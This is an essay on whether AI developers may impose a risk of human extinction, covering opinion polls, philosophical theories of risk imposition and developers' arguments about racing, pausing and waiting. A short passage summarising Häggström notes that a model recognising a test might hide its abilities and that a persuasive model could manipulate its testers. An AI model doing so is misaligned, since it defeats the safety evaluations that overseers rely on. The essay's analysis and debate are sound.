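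The timing of the September polls probably affected their results less than one might expect. Public First began its survey five days after Coxon's resignation, when many respondents would have seen the news. But in February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in the autumn. Pew let people say they were unsure, and 16% did, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Quinnipiac's result on whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life had also barely changed since March. SARA's technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), so the events of September can't explain its results.

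Worry about extinction doesn't necessarily make AI a political priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 American registered voters from late May and early June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Some may have said extinction was likely without much conviction, while others may believe it but think their vote can't change the outcome.

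### Opinion in other countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the most careful international comparison, a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants saw pairs of invented regulatory proposals and said which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or companies, and set rules nationally or internationally. Because each proposal combined these features, someone who wanted safety might have to accept an arrangement they otherwise disliked.

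Participants chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones (roughly 56% to 44%). That majority is much smaller than the 81% in Quinnipiac's poll, perhaps because participants had to weigh several features at once. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and modest in India. Participants in China also chose safety-first proposals more often, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

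India and China have more than a third of the world's population, so American and British polls probably exaggerate how strongly people worldwide would favour safety. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in both countries may care more about growth driven by technology. That partly fits Jones's prediction that poorer people are more willing to accept risk for growth, but the preference for safety was weakest in China, which is much richer than India. The experiment also dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and war. People who accept some risk to jobs or privacy in return for innovation might still refuse a risk of extinction.

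In 2025 surveys across 25 countries, the Pew Research Center found that more people were concerned than excited about AI. Respondents had more trust in their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than in the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based. GZERO Media (2026) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

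Extinction seems more remote to many people outside the United States. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25% of 3,543 Australians surveyed in October 2025 thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that people in several Western countries ranked AI low among likely causes of extinction. Some of the Australians who refused a 1% risk may therefore have thought the actual risk was close to zero.

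### Where the public and developers differ

Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% and Hubinger's of over 10% are at least ten times the risk that half of SARA's respondents refused. If these estimates are right, the world is running a risk far above what many people say they would accept. This doesn't show that developers are ten times more tolerant of risk than the public, because the developers' figures are estimates of the risk, not limits on the risk they would accept. Amodei has said that 25% is too high.

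Beliefs about the danger may not differ much, at least between Americans and the more worried developers. If "likely" means a probability above 50%, the 27% of Jain's voters who thought extinction likely would alone put the average voter's estimate above 13%. That is within Amodei's range and not far below the 16.2% average among AI researchers in 2023. The comparison is rough because the questions described different events and people use the word "likely" loosely. Percentages would be better, but they have their own problems. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents gave the likelihood of extinction on a slider that started at 0%, which may have lowered their answers.

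Beliefs about the benefits seem to differ much more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Under the cutoff formula, someone who expects to be worse off even if AI development succeeds should refuse any added risk of extinction, however much they enjoy gambling. Many developers expect cures for major diseases and enormous wealth, so they could accept a risk of several per cent even if they had the same attitude to risk as this person.

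The public's pessimism about AI varies by use. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 34.9% thought it would make life worse. But 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes. Developers might therefore find more support for a system that does medical research than for AI in general.

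Developers and the public may also be imagining different alternatives. SARA's respondents could choose a world in which everyone waits ten years and the risk falls, but no company can bring that about by stopping alone. A developer could therefore support the ten-year delay, as 80% of the Australians did, and still continue developing AI.

The evidence that developers tolerate more risk is thinner. SARA's 1% question specified the benefits and half of respondents still refused, so disagreement about the benefits can't fully explain the refusals unless respondents doubted they would get them. The closest comparison from the developer side is Aaronson's limit of up to 2%, which he gave for a different benefit. If he would accept the same risk for SARA's benefits, his answer would put him with the roughly half of Australians who didn't refuse. One person's limit can't represent an industry,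 and no published survey seems to have presented the same trade-off to both developers and the public.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation, but less strongly than other people did. They also preferred government authority to company authority more strongly than others did. This is indirect evidence about AI developers, most of whom would belong to this group. If developers resemble the rest of the group, they may be only modestly more tolerant of risk than the public, and they might be more willing to let governments set the rules.

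## When it is permissible to expose others to a risk without their consent

The Australians who refused a 1% risk of catastrophe live with many smaller risks they were never asked to accept, such as those from other people's driving. Philosophers have tried since the 1970s to explain which risks people may impose on others. Most of their examples involve one victim or a few thousand, and some of their answers change when everyone is at risk.

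### Adding up benefits and harms

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of each harm by its severity, add up the results, and accept a risk if the expected benefits outweigh the total. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, illustrates the best argument for this method with seat belts. Suppose a region expects 300 road deaths a year if belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance variations mostly cancel out, so a law requiring belts really will save about 100 people a year.

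The argument doesn't apply to a decision that people make only once. Hansson compares a 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that kills 50 people with a 1-in-10 chance of an event that kills one. The larger event has the lower expected death toll (0.05 against 0.1), but someone who chooses it can't count on saving anybody. A regulator who makes thousands of such decisions can expect good and bad luck to even out. Hansson notes that luck can't even out this way for a disaster as large as nuclear war. It can't for extinction either, because nobody would be left to make the later decisions.

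Even if the average number of lives lost is the best guide available, the result can depend on whether future people are counted. On Bostrom's way of counting, a 10% risk of extinction takes as many lives on average as about 13 years of ordinary deaths. Taking the risk would therefore save lives on average if refusing it delayed an end to those deaths by more than 13 years. But Häggström quotes Bostrom's estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, and a 10% risk of losing them is an average loss of 125,000 times the present population. No benefit to people now alive could make up for that loss, though superintelligence might if it also prevented extinction from other causes.

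This method also ignores who bears the harm. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas outside, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because that would be unfair to him. A defender of expected value would answer that the ten neighbours expected to die have as much claim to live as he does, even though nobody knows yet who they are.

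When the danger is extinction, everyone faces the same 10% risk, so nobody is in the repairman's position. But the benefits could be very unequal, and a person who expected nothing from AI could complain that others were risking her life for their own gain.

### A right not to be endangered

Many people believe that rights limit what others may do to them, even for a greater total benefit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether imposing a small chance of death on someone violates their rights, as killing them does. If it always did, all driving would violate somebody's rights.

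Rights theorists could ignore risks below some limit, such as one in a million. Nozick objected that this doesn't fit a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If no theft is too small to count, it is hard to explain why some probabilities of harm should be too small to count. Hansson adds that rights theorists have no method for choosing the limit, so they would have to borrow one from another theory.

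Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. When a careful driver hits a pedestrian, there is usually a special explanation, such as a burst tyre. If someone loads one bullet into a gun with a thousand chambers, spins the cylinder and shoots you, no special explanation is needed, because the gun has worked as it should. On an approach like this, the gunman could violate your rights when the driver does not, even if both were equally likely to kill you.

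A 10% risk of extinction is far above any plausible limit, so a rights theorist could permit it only if something very important overrode the right. Smith's distinction would matter more if developers reduced their estimate to one in 10,000. If they still could not reliably control the system, a loss of control would need no special explanation, and the risk would resemble the gunman's more than the driver's.

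People can waive their rights by consenting, but in a large society, giving everyone a veto would block almost everything. Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson replies that reasonable people use different rules for choosing under risk, and nobody has shown that they would reach the same agreement.

### Exchanging risks

Hansson proposes that people have a right not to be put at risk, and works out when others may override it. If any larger benefit were enough to override the right, a factory owner could poison one neighbour to benefit many customers. But nobody could drive if each risk had to bring a greater benefit to the person who bears it, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey.

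Drivers expose one another to similar risks, and each gains from being allowed to drive. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks. You might live near a factory whose products you never use, while one of its customers lives near another factory that makes things you do use. You can both be better off overall, even though neither of you benefits from the factory nearby.

Such a system could still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore concludes that a person's exposure must be part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Someone who wants to put Ms Smith at risk must then justify exposing her, not just show that the risk is worthwhile overall.

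Developers who imposed a 10% risk of extinction would struggle to meet this condition. Most people have no comparable risk to impose in return, and nobody has guaranteed them a fair share of the gains. An exchange of risks also takes time to even out, because a person who loses from one risk may gain from a later one, and extinction would rule out any later gains.

A developer could object that AI is part of a much older system of technological development. Nearly everyone alive has benefited from technology, including many people whom earlier technologies endangered. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and doesn't say how broadly to define the system, and a broad enough definition would permit almost any risk. The best reply is probably that including each new risk in the system has to be justified separately, just as a surgeon can't defend a reckless operation by pointing to the good that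 medicine has done.

### Whether each person could reasonably object

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed contractualism, the view that an action is permissible only if it is justified by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) explains that contractualists compare people's objections one at a time, so a minor inconvenience to a million people can't outweigh one person's death.

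Contractualists disagree about how risk affects the strength of a person's objection. On the ex ante view, the strength depends on her prospects before anyone knows what will happen, so a one-in-a-million chance of dying gives her only a weak objection. On the ex post view, anyone who dies has a full-strength objection, however unlikely the death was.

Johann Frick, who defended the ex ante view in 2015, imagined a million children threatened by a deadly virus. A safe vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a paralysed leg. A risky vaccine would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Every child has better prospects with the risky vaccine, so it is the better choice on the ex ante view. But about 1,000 children would die, and on the ex post view each of them would have a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg.

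The ex ante view doesn't always rule out a 10% risk of extinction. Suppose that only years of life matter and that AI would add six years to everyone's life if it went well. A child with 80 years left would lose 2.6 years on average by taking the risk, and a woman with nine years left would gain 4.5. The woman's objection to refusing the risk is therefore stronger than the child's objection to taking it. If AI added only four years, the child would lose 4.4 and the woman would gain 2.7, so the child's objection would be stronger. If AI added about nine years or more, even the child would gain on average, and nobody could object on these grounds.

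Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the ex ante view has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends the ex post view instead. But the ex post view makes the size of the risk irrelevant, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is as objectionable as a 10% chance. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles in effect add up harms and benefits. She says the rest work only in "a handful of oddball cases" and would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary life. Even refusing to build AI might fail the ex post test, because someone who dies of a disease that AI would have cured loses just as much as someone whom AI kills.

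Scanlon tried to avoid this result by considering a principle that lets dangerous projects proceed if a certain level of care has gone into reducing the risk (quoted in the forum post *Risks and impositions*). People injured anyway have a reason to reject this principle, but people who depend on such projects have a reason to reject a stricter one. A developer would find it hard to rely on the principle at a 10% risk of extinction. Anthropic, for example, has no plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Hubinger, so it can't yet say what adequate care would involve.

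It may also matter whether the 10% reflects objective chance or ignorance. Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that an objection should weaken when the harm is objectively unlikely, but not merely because people don't know whether it will happen. Much of the uncertainty about AI could be ignorance. Perhaps current training methods are bound to produce either a safe superintelligence or a deadly one, and researchers can't tell which. If they are bound to produce a deadly one, then on Steuwer's view everyone would have an objection of nearly full strength, even though the best available estimate was 10%.

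Contractualists may also struggle to count the generations that an extinction would prevent from being born. Zameska compares firing at someone with a revolver that has a bullet in one of its six chambers to destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Both acts have the same chance of killing one person. Zameska thinks a contractualist who had to choose should destroy the box, because people owe justification only to those who actually exist, and the box may be empty. If that is right, only the people killed by an extinction have an objection to it, not those who never exist because of it.

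### Being at someone else's mercy

People sometimes object to a risk even when nobody has been hurt. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) use this case to argue that imposing a risk on people can wrong them by placing them under someone else's unchecked power.

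Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination. Their standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The master might never interfere, but he could at any time without penalty, so the man is not free. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the people of Chandler were in a milder version of this position. Companies had moved their tests to Arizona to avoid stricter rules in California, and the residents had no part in the decision.

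Maheshwari and Nyholm would add to Hansson's rule the condition that the system of risk-taking must not involve domination. They write that domination comes in degrees and is worse when people depend heavily on whoever imposes the risk and can't easily leave. When the risk is extinction, nobody can leave. Courts, regulators and investors place some limits on developers' power, but they do so mainly by threatening penalties, and nobody could penalise a company after extinction.

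This account seems to condemn too much, since even someone who throws a frisbee in a park decides alone to put strangers at a slight risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this is a reason against playing, but that the benefits of letting people play can outweigh it. A developer could likewise argue that the benefits of a cure for cancer outweigh the reason against imposing its risk. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible regardless of its benefits, which is hard to reconcile with their reply about the frisbee. They could answer that domination comes in degrees. A frisbee player has little power over people who can move away, while a developer who could end everyone's life would have close to the most power anyone could have over others.

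Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people a say in the risks they bear and a way to challenge those risks, because compensation alone would leave people just as dependent. Their objection is therefore mainly about legitimacy. If people had real control over the decision, a 10% risk of extinction need not subject anyone to domination, although it might still be a terrible choice.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

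Even a decision-maker who knows the odds and how much people value each outcome still has to decide how cautious to be on their behalf. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that separates this kind of caution from the value of the outcomes. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, gives the formula. It starts with the score of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two outcomes, the risk-weighted expected utility is

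*u*(worst) + *r*(*p*) × (*u*(best) − *u*(worst)).

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility, which is the average score. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome.

Suppose catastrophe has a utility of 0, the status quo 80 and success 100, and AI has an 85% chance of success and a 15% chance of catastrophe. The expected utility of going ahead is 0.85 × 100 = 85, which is more than 80, so someone who maximizes expected utility will proceed. A more cautious person who weights the chance of success by *r*(*p*) = *p*² gets 0.85² × 100 = 72.25 and will refuse, even though both people agree about the odds and the value of every outcome.

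These scores have the same proportions as Ben's, and his cutoff risk was 20%. The weighting *p*² lowers the cutoff to about 10.6%, so at a 10% risk of extinction the cautious person would narrowly go ahead, with a score of 81. With *r*(*p*) = *p*³, the cutoff would be about 7.2% and they would refuse the 10% risk.

Thoma gives a medical example of the same kind of disagreement. One treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The risky treatment shortens life by only 1.8 years on average, but either choice seems reasonable. A doctor who must choose for the patient therefore needs to know whose attitude to risk to follow.

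Buchak argues that the doctor should follow the patient's attitude to risk if the doctor knows it, and otherwise use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. No reasonable person, Buchak argues, could blame the doctor for being too careful within those limits, but someone could blame the doctor for taking too much risk. In a lecture, Buchak (2026) also linked taking risks for another person to distributing benefits and burdens fairly. On this approach, a person's possible futures are a little like separate people, and a cautious choice protects the one who would be worst off.

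If developers followed Buchak's default for the billions of people whose attitudes to risk they don't know, their own appetite for risk would be irrelevant. They would have to refuse a 10% risk of extinction if it were reasonable to weight a probability *p* as *p*³. Buchak's theory doesn't specify how cautious a reasonable person can be, so a developer could argue that *p*³ is too cautious.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the attitudes to risk of everyone affected and giving extra weight to the more cautious ones. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) describes his example of a hiker leading a group that is roped together in bad weather. The leader could climb on for a magnificent view but can't consult the others, and knows that a few of them would rather go down. Most people think the leader should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest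 a simpler explanation, that the leader has a duty to avoid exposing the others to a serious risk of harm they haven't agreed to. They claim only that this duty would explain people's intuitions better than Pettigrew's proposal does, not that it exists.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find no good reason to give cautious attitudes extra weight, since an adventurous person could complain just as reasonably about a missed opportunity. Giving a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash seems fine, even if the friend might dislike gambling. Pettigrew avoids condemning the gift by restricting his rule to cases that involve harm, but they think objecting to the harm directly would be more natural. Extinction plainly involves harm, so the raffle example does little to justify developers in risking it.

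Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, defends taking more risk for another person in some cases. She thinks this is easier to justify when both the decision-maker and the person affected are vulnerable and have only bad options. For instance, someone dying of an incurable disease might reasonably want others to gamble for them, which could justify offering them a dangerous experimental drug. Gambling with the lives of everyone who is healthy would be harder to justify.

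Thoma thinks that whether we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk depends on what those attitudes are. People may value some chances for their own sake, so that a reckless choice deprives them of something even if it turns out well. If so, others have as much reason to respect their attitude to risk as any of their other values. But an attitude to risk may just be a person's way of pursuing goals. Thoma compares this to a shopper's habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces, which a friend shopping for them has no obligation to copy. In that case, the reason to follow other people's attitudes would be much weaker, although Thoma allows that a cautious character might still matter to a person's identity.

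Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject the idea that people's attitudes to risk determine what is good for them, and argue against it using two imaginary policies. Under the first, Ann certainly gets a small benefit and Bob has a 1% chance of a large one. Under the second, Ann has a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing, and Bob has a 2% chance of the small benefit. Buchak's theory allows both Ann and Bob to prefer the first policy. Yet both policies give a 99% chance that one person gets a small benefit and the other gets nothing, and a 1% chance that one gets a small benefit and the other a large one. An impartial planner who doesn't mind who gets which benefit should therefore have no preference between the policies.

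Future people create further difficulties, since decisions made now affect who will be born and how cautious they will be. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen objects to claims that respect for others' attitudes requires caution in choices that mainly affect future people. Pettigrew argues that a sufficiently cautious person might even work to hasten extinction, because humanity risks a long and miserable future if it continues. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that preventing the misery directly would probably be better, and that trying to end humanity could make a miserable future more likely. The worked example avoids this problem only because it treats catastrophe as the worst possible outcome.

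### Häggström's case against the developers

Häggström applies several of these ideas to AI without committing to any one theory. If a new model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, it would kill 8,000 people on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't base his argument on this calculation, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. He estimates that the risk the world now faces is in double-digit percentages, and at that level the problem hardly arises.

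He thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that current safety tests can't show this. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet. A model that recognises a test might hide its abilities, so its results are trustworthy only if the testers already know that it won't deceive them. The testers themselves may be at risk, because a highly persuasive model could manipulate them before they discovered how persuasive it was.

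Häggström finds a precedent in the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but they still recommended further work in their report. The project tested the bomb in July 1945 anyway. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it similarly reported that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed. Neither decision led to catastrophe, but Häggström argues that the people in charge didn't know this beforehand.

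Häggström concludes that it is morally impermissible for companies to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone. His demand for proof fits Hansson's view well, since whoever wants to override a right should supply the reasons. It is less clear what would count as a guarantee, because he accepts that no technology is perfectly safe and doesn't say what level of risk he would allow. He also says little about the people who would die if AI came later, so someone who compares expected benefits and harms might accept all his criticisms of the tests and still want to go ahead.

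### Where the views agree and where they part

Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, argues that decision-makers who are unsure which moral theory is right should not simply average them. In his example, a government considering a pandemic lockdown gives a theory of social justice a 50% chance of being right, utilitarianism 30% and libertarianism 20%. It scores each policy under each theory and weights the scores by these probabilities. A full lockdown gets the highest total, 31 points, while a partial lockdown and no lockdown get 26 each. Van de Poel objects that the theories share no common scale, and that citizens deserve reasons for a decision, which a weighted score can't provide. He would rather have decision-makers look for a position that fits together the principles and judgements they find most convincing.

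These views allow people to drive because traffic deaths are frequent enough for averages to be reliable and each journey is very unlikely to kill anyone. Drivers also expose one another to similar risks, must take reasonable care and answer to the courts if they don't. A 10% risk of extinction that a company imposes on its own judgement meets none of these conditions. Van de Poel also lists the criterion that a risk is acceptable to the extent that people can reverse, repair or compensate for the harm. Extinction would fail this criterion at any probability.

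Even if the risk fails all these conditions, large enough benefits could still justify it on some views. But each view rules out a 10% risk if a safer route would bring everyone nearly the same benefits just as soon. A developer who wants to go ahead must therefore at least show that no such route is available.

If there were no safer route, the views would lead to different conclusions. Someone who goes by expected value could approve the risk without asking anyone, and an ex ante contractualist could approve it if everyone's prospects improved. Hansson would also require that each person get a fair share of the benefits. Buchak would want enough caution to satisfy the most careful reasonable person, which might rule out a 10% risk but allow a 5% risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm would hold that a company with unchecked power over everyone's survival wrongs people even if the risk is one in a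 thousand and the catastrophe never happens.

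## The reasons developers give for going ahead

Whether a developer is justified in running a 10% risk of extinction depends heavily on whether a safer route exists. The most common defence is that no company can take a safer route alone, because its rivals would build the technology anyway. Developers also argue that careful builders make a good outcome more likely, that people will die because of delays, and that giving a high estimate of the risk today doesn't commit anyone to running it later.

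### Others will build it anyway

Amodei gives the fullest statement of the competition argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". In his view, the method for building powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself wherever someone has enough data and computing power. He expects authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. The technology has enormous economic and military value, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement to give it up.

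US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made a shorter version of the argument on the day Coxon resigned. He said the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

This reasoning can be sound for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them. In a hypothetical example, the chance that AI kills everyone is 24% if a careful company stays out of the race, 23% if it joins, and 5% if every company waits until the technology is safer. The careful company can't make the others wait, so it compares 24% with 23% and joins. With eight billion people at risk, joining saves 80 million lives on average, but if every company waited, that would save another 1.44 billion.

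In this example, a company that cared only about survival would wait as long as the others did, so it would need only an assurance that they were waiting. Bessent's remark suggests a harder problem, because a government that badly wants to win might race even if its rival had stopped, and a rival that knows this has little reason to stop.

A company's decision to join the race may also affect the chance that companies agree to wait. Suppose that chance is 10% if the company joins. If staying out would raise it to about 15%, perhaps because fewer companies would have to agree, joining has no benefit. But if joining made an agreement five percentage points more likely, it would reduce the risk further, by almost as much as the company does by being careful.

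The argument also assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals, as Coxon says Anthropic's staff believe theirs is. Every developer can believe this about itself, even though it can be true of at most one.

### Whether companies could wait together

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

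Yet OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. Pachocki thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he doesn't think researchers collectively should greatly accelerate AI research. His company is therefore in much the same position as the careful company in the example. On the day he published the essay, OpenAI reported that its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

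Pachocki also says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but prioritizes self-improvement. In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as evidence that developers can steer the technology, and he blames competition for the dangerous direction it is taking. If he is right, Amodei's picture of AI emerging from data and computing power leaves out a choice that companies make.

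Amodei's position seems to have shifted. He described a substantial slowdown as untenable, then eight months later called for the industry to slow down. He might reply that a country with a lead has room to slow down a little. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were level, both would have good reason to keep pushing ahead, and he used this to defend American limits on chip sales to China. But when one country tries to build a lead, its rival has a reason to speed up.

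A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, criticises Amodei for treating China as an existential threat and never mentioning the United Nations. This criticism doesn't show that China would agree to stop, but Amodei's claim that nobody could persuade it is a prediction, and the two governments have at least begun to talk. In May 2026 their delegations discussed safeguards for AI at a summit in Beijing (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models from criminals and other non-state groups. Such a protocol is much easier to agree on than a pause, because neither government wants terrorists to have these models.

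Amodei's doubts about enforcement are reasonable but probably too strong, because training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Bostrom suggests the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest centres are idle. This would gain time without stopping progress. Suppose the computing power behind the largest models quadruples every year, and better algorithms triple what each chip can do over the same period. If governments froze the computing power, five years of progress would take about 11.

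Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might drive the work underground, into the military, or to less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance explosively when the pause ended. These dangers are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some would be smaller if the pause were short.

Companies may also be helping to prevent the restraint they ask for. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that works against common rules can't convincingly cite their absence as its reason for racing.

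### What careful builders have changed

Anthropic's founders thought that somebody careful should be among the leading AI developers. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had forecast AI's rapid improvement when models cost only $1,000 or $10,000 to train. They realised it would probably have serious consequences for national security, and he gave this as part of the background to their decision to leave.

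There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced the law and its rivals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei says the company helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. He had earlier written that other companies had adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. Pachocki partly corroborates this by describing training against a "spec" or "constitution" as a core part of how developers make AI assistants. He also names Anthropic's safety policy alongside OpenAI's as a model for mandatory standards.

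It is harder to know what would have happened without Anthropic. States might have passed similar laws anyway, and disclosure alone doesn't stop a dangerous project. Mowshowitz also complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic has cited its preference for narrowly targeted regulation to argue against bills that were already narrow, such as California's SB 1047.

Amodei's June essay calls for much more than disclosure. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could then block any model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Strict rules could protect Anthropic's position and still make everyone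 safer, so the accusation is a reason to examine the proposal's details but not to dismiss it.

A careful company can also speed up the race without neglecting safety itself. Suppose one developer is a year ahead of its rivals and could spend most of that year on safety tests and still be first. If a careful newcomer gets within three months of it, the leader can spend only three months on tests before it falls behind. Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company one of the more attractive kinds, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that leads are now months long.

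OpenAI makes a similar case. Pachocki writes that around 2017 the company sought far more computing power because it believed that only a developer at the frontier could influence the effects of advanced AI. Both companies therefore want to lead partly to make the technology safer, and each gives the other a reason to hurry. Nobody seems to have measured how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive as a result, so Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the overall risk remains a judgement.

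His best example of useful influence has the same weakness. He says the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview proved to governments that AI matters for national security. The warning was valuable, but Anthropic produced it by building the dangerous ability. Anthropic gave the world time to prepare if a less careful company would soon have released an equally capable model, but otherwise it created the danger it warned about.

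Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them for defence. He expects AI agents that pursue their own objectives and fears that AI will help people engineer pathogens. But he says AI for defence must be aligned, and he doesn't think any developer has made enough progress on alignment to keep scaling at full speed for long. He also sees a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with the best models now available, and this work doesn't require a more powerful model.

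### The cost of waiting

Bostrom's case for going ahead doesn't depend on competition. In his simplest model, the only choice is to go ahead now or never, but he uses his later models to work out how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk.

Before superintelligence, everyone now alive has the same chance *m*₀ of dying every year, which he sets at 1/40. After a successful launch it falls to *m*₁, or 1/1,400, and a failed launch kills everyone immediately. If safety research reduces the risk of failure at a steady rate *r*, people live longest on average if the launch happens as soon as the risk has fallen to

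(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Waiting makes the launch safer, but about one person in 40 dies during each year of delay. At first the extra safety can be worth those deaths. As the risk shrinks, each further year removes less of it, until waiting loses more years of life than it saves.

Suppose the risk is 10% today and halves every year, which makes *r* about 0.69. The best plan is to wait about 19 months, by which time the risk is 3.4%. In the model, waiting raises the average remaining life from 1,260 years to about 1,302. If research reduced the risk by less than about 20% a year, it would be better to launch at once and accept the 10%. The table gives some of the waiting times Bostrom calculates.

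| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits get longer if people care less about the distant future, and shorter if superintelligence also makes life better. Bostrom then considers the possibility that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can study the system itself. He imagines very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many versions of this model, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before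 full deployment.

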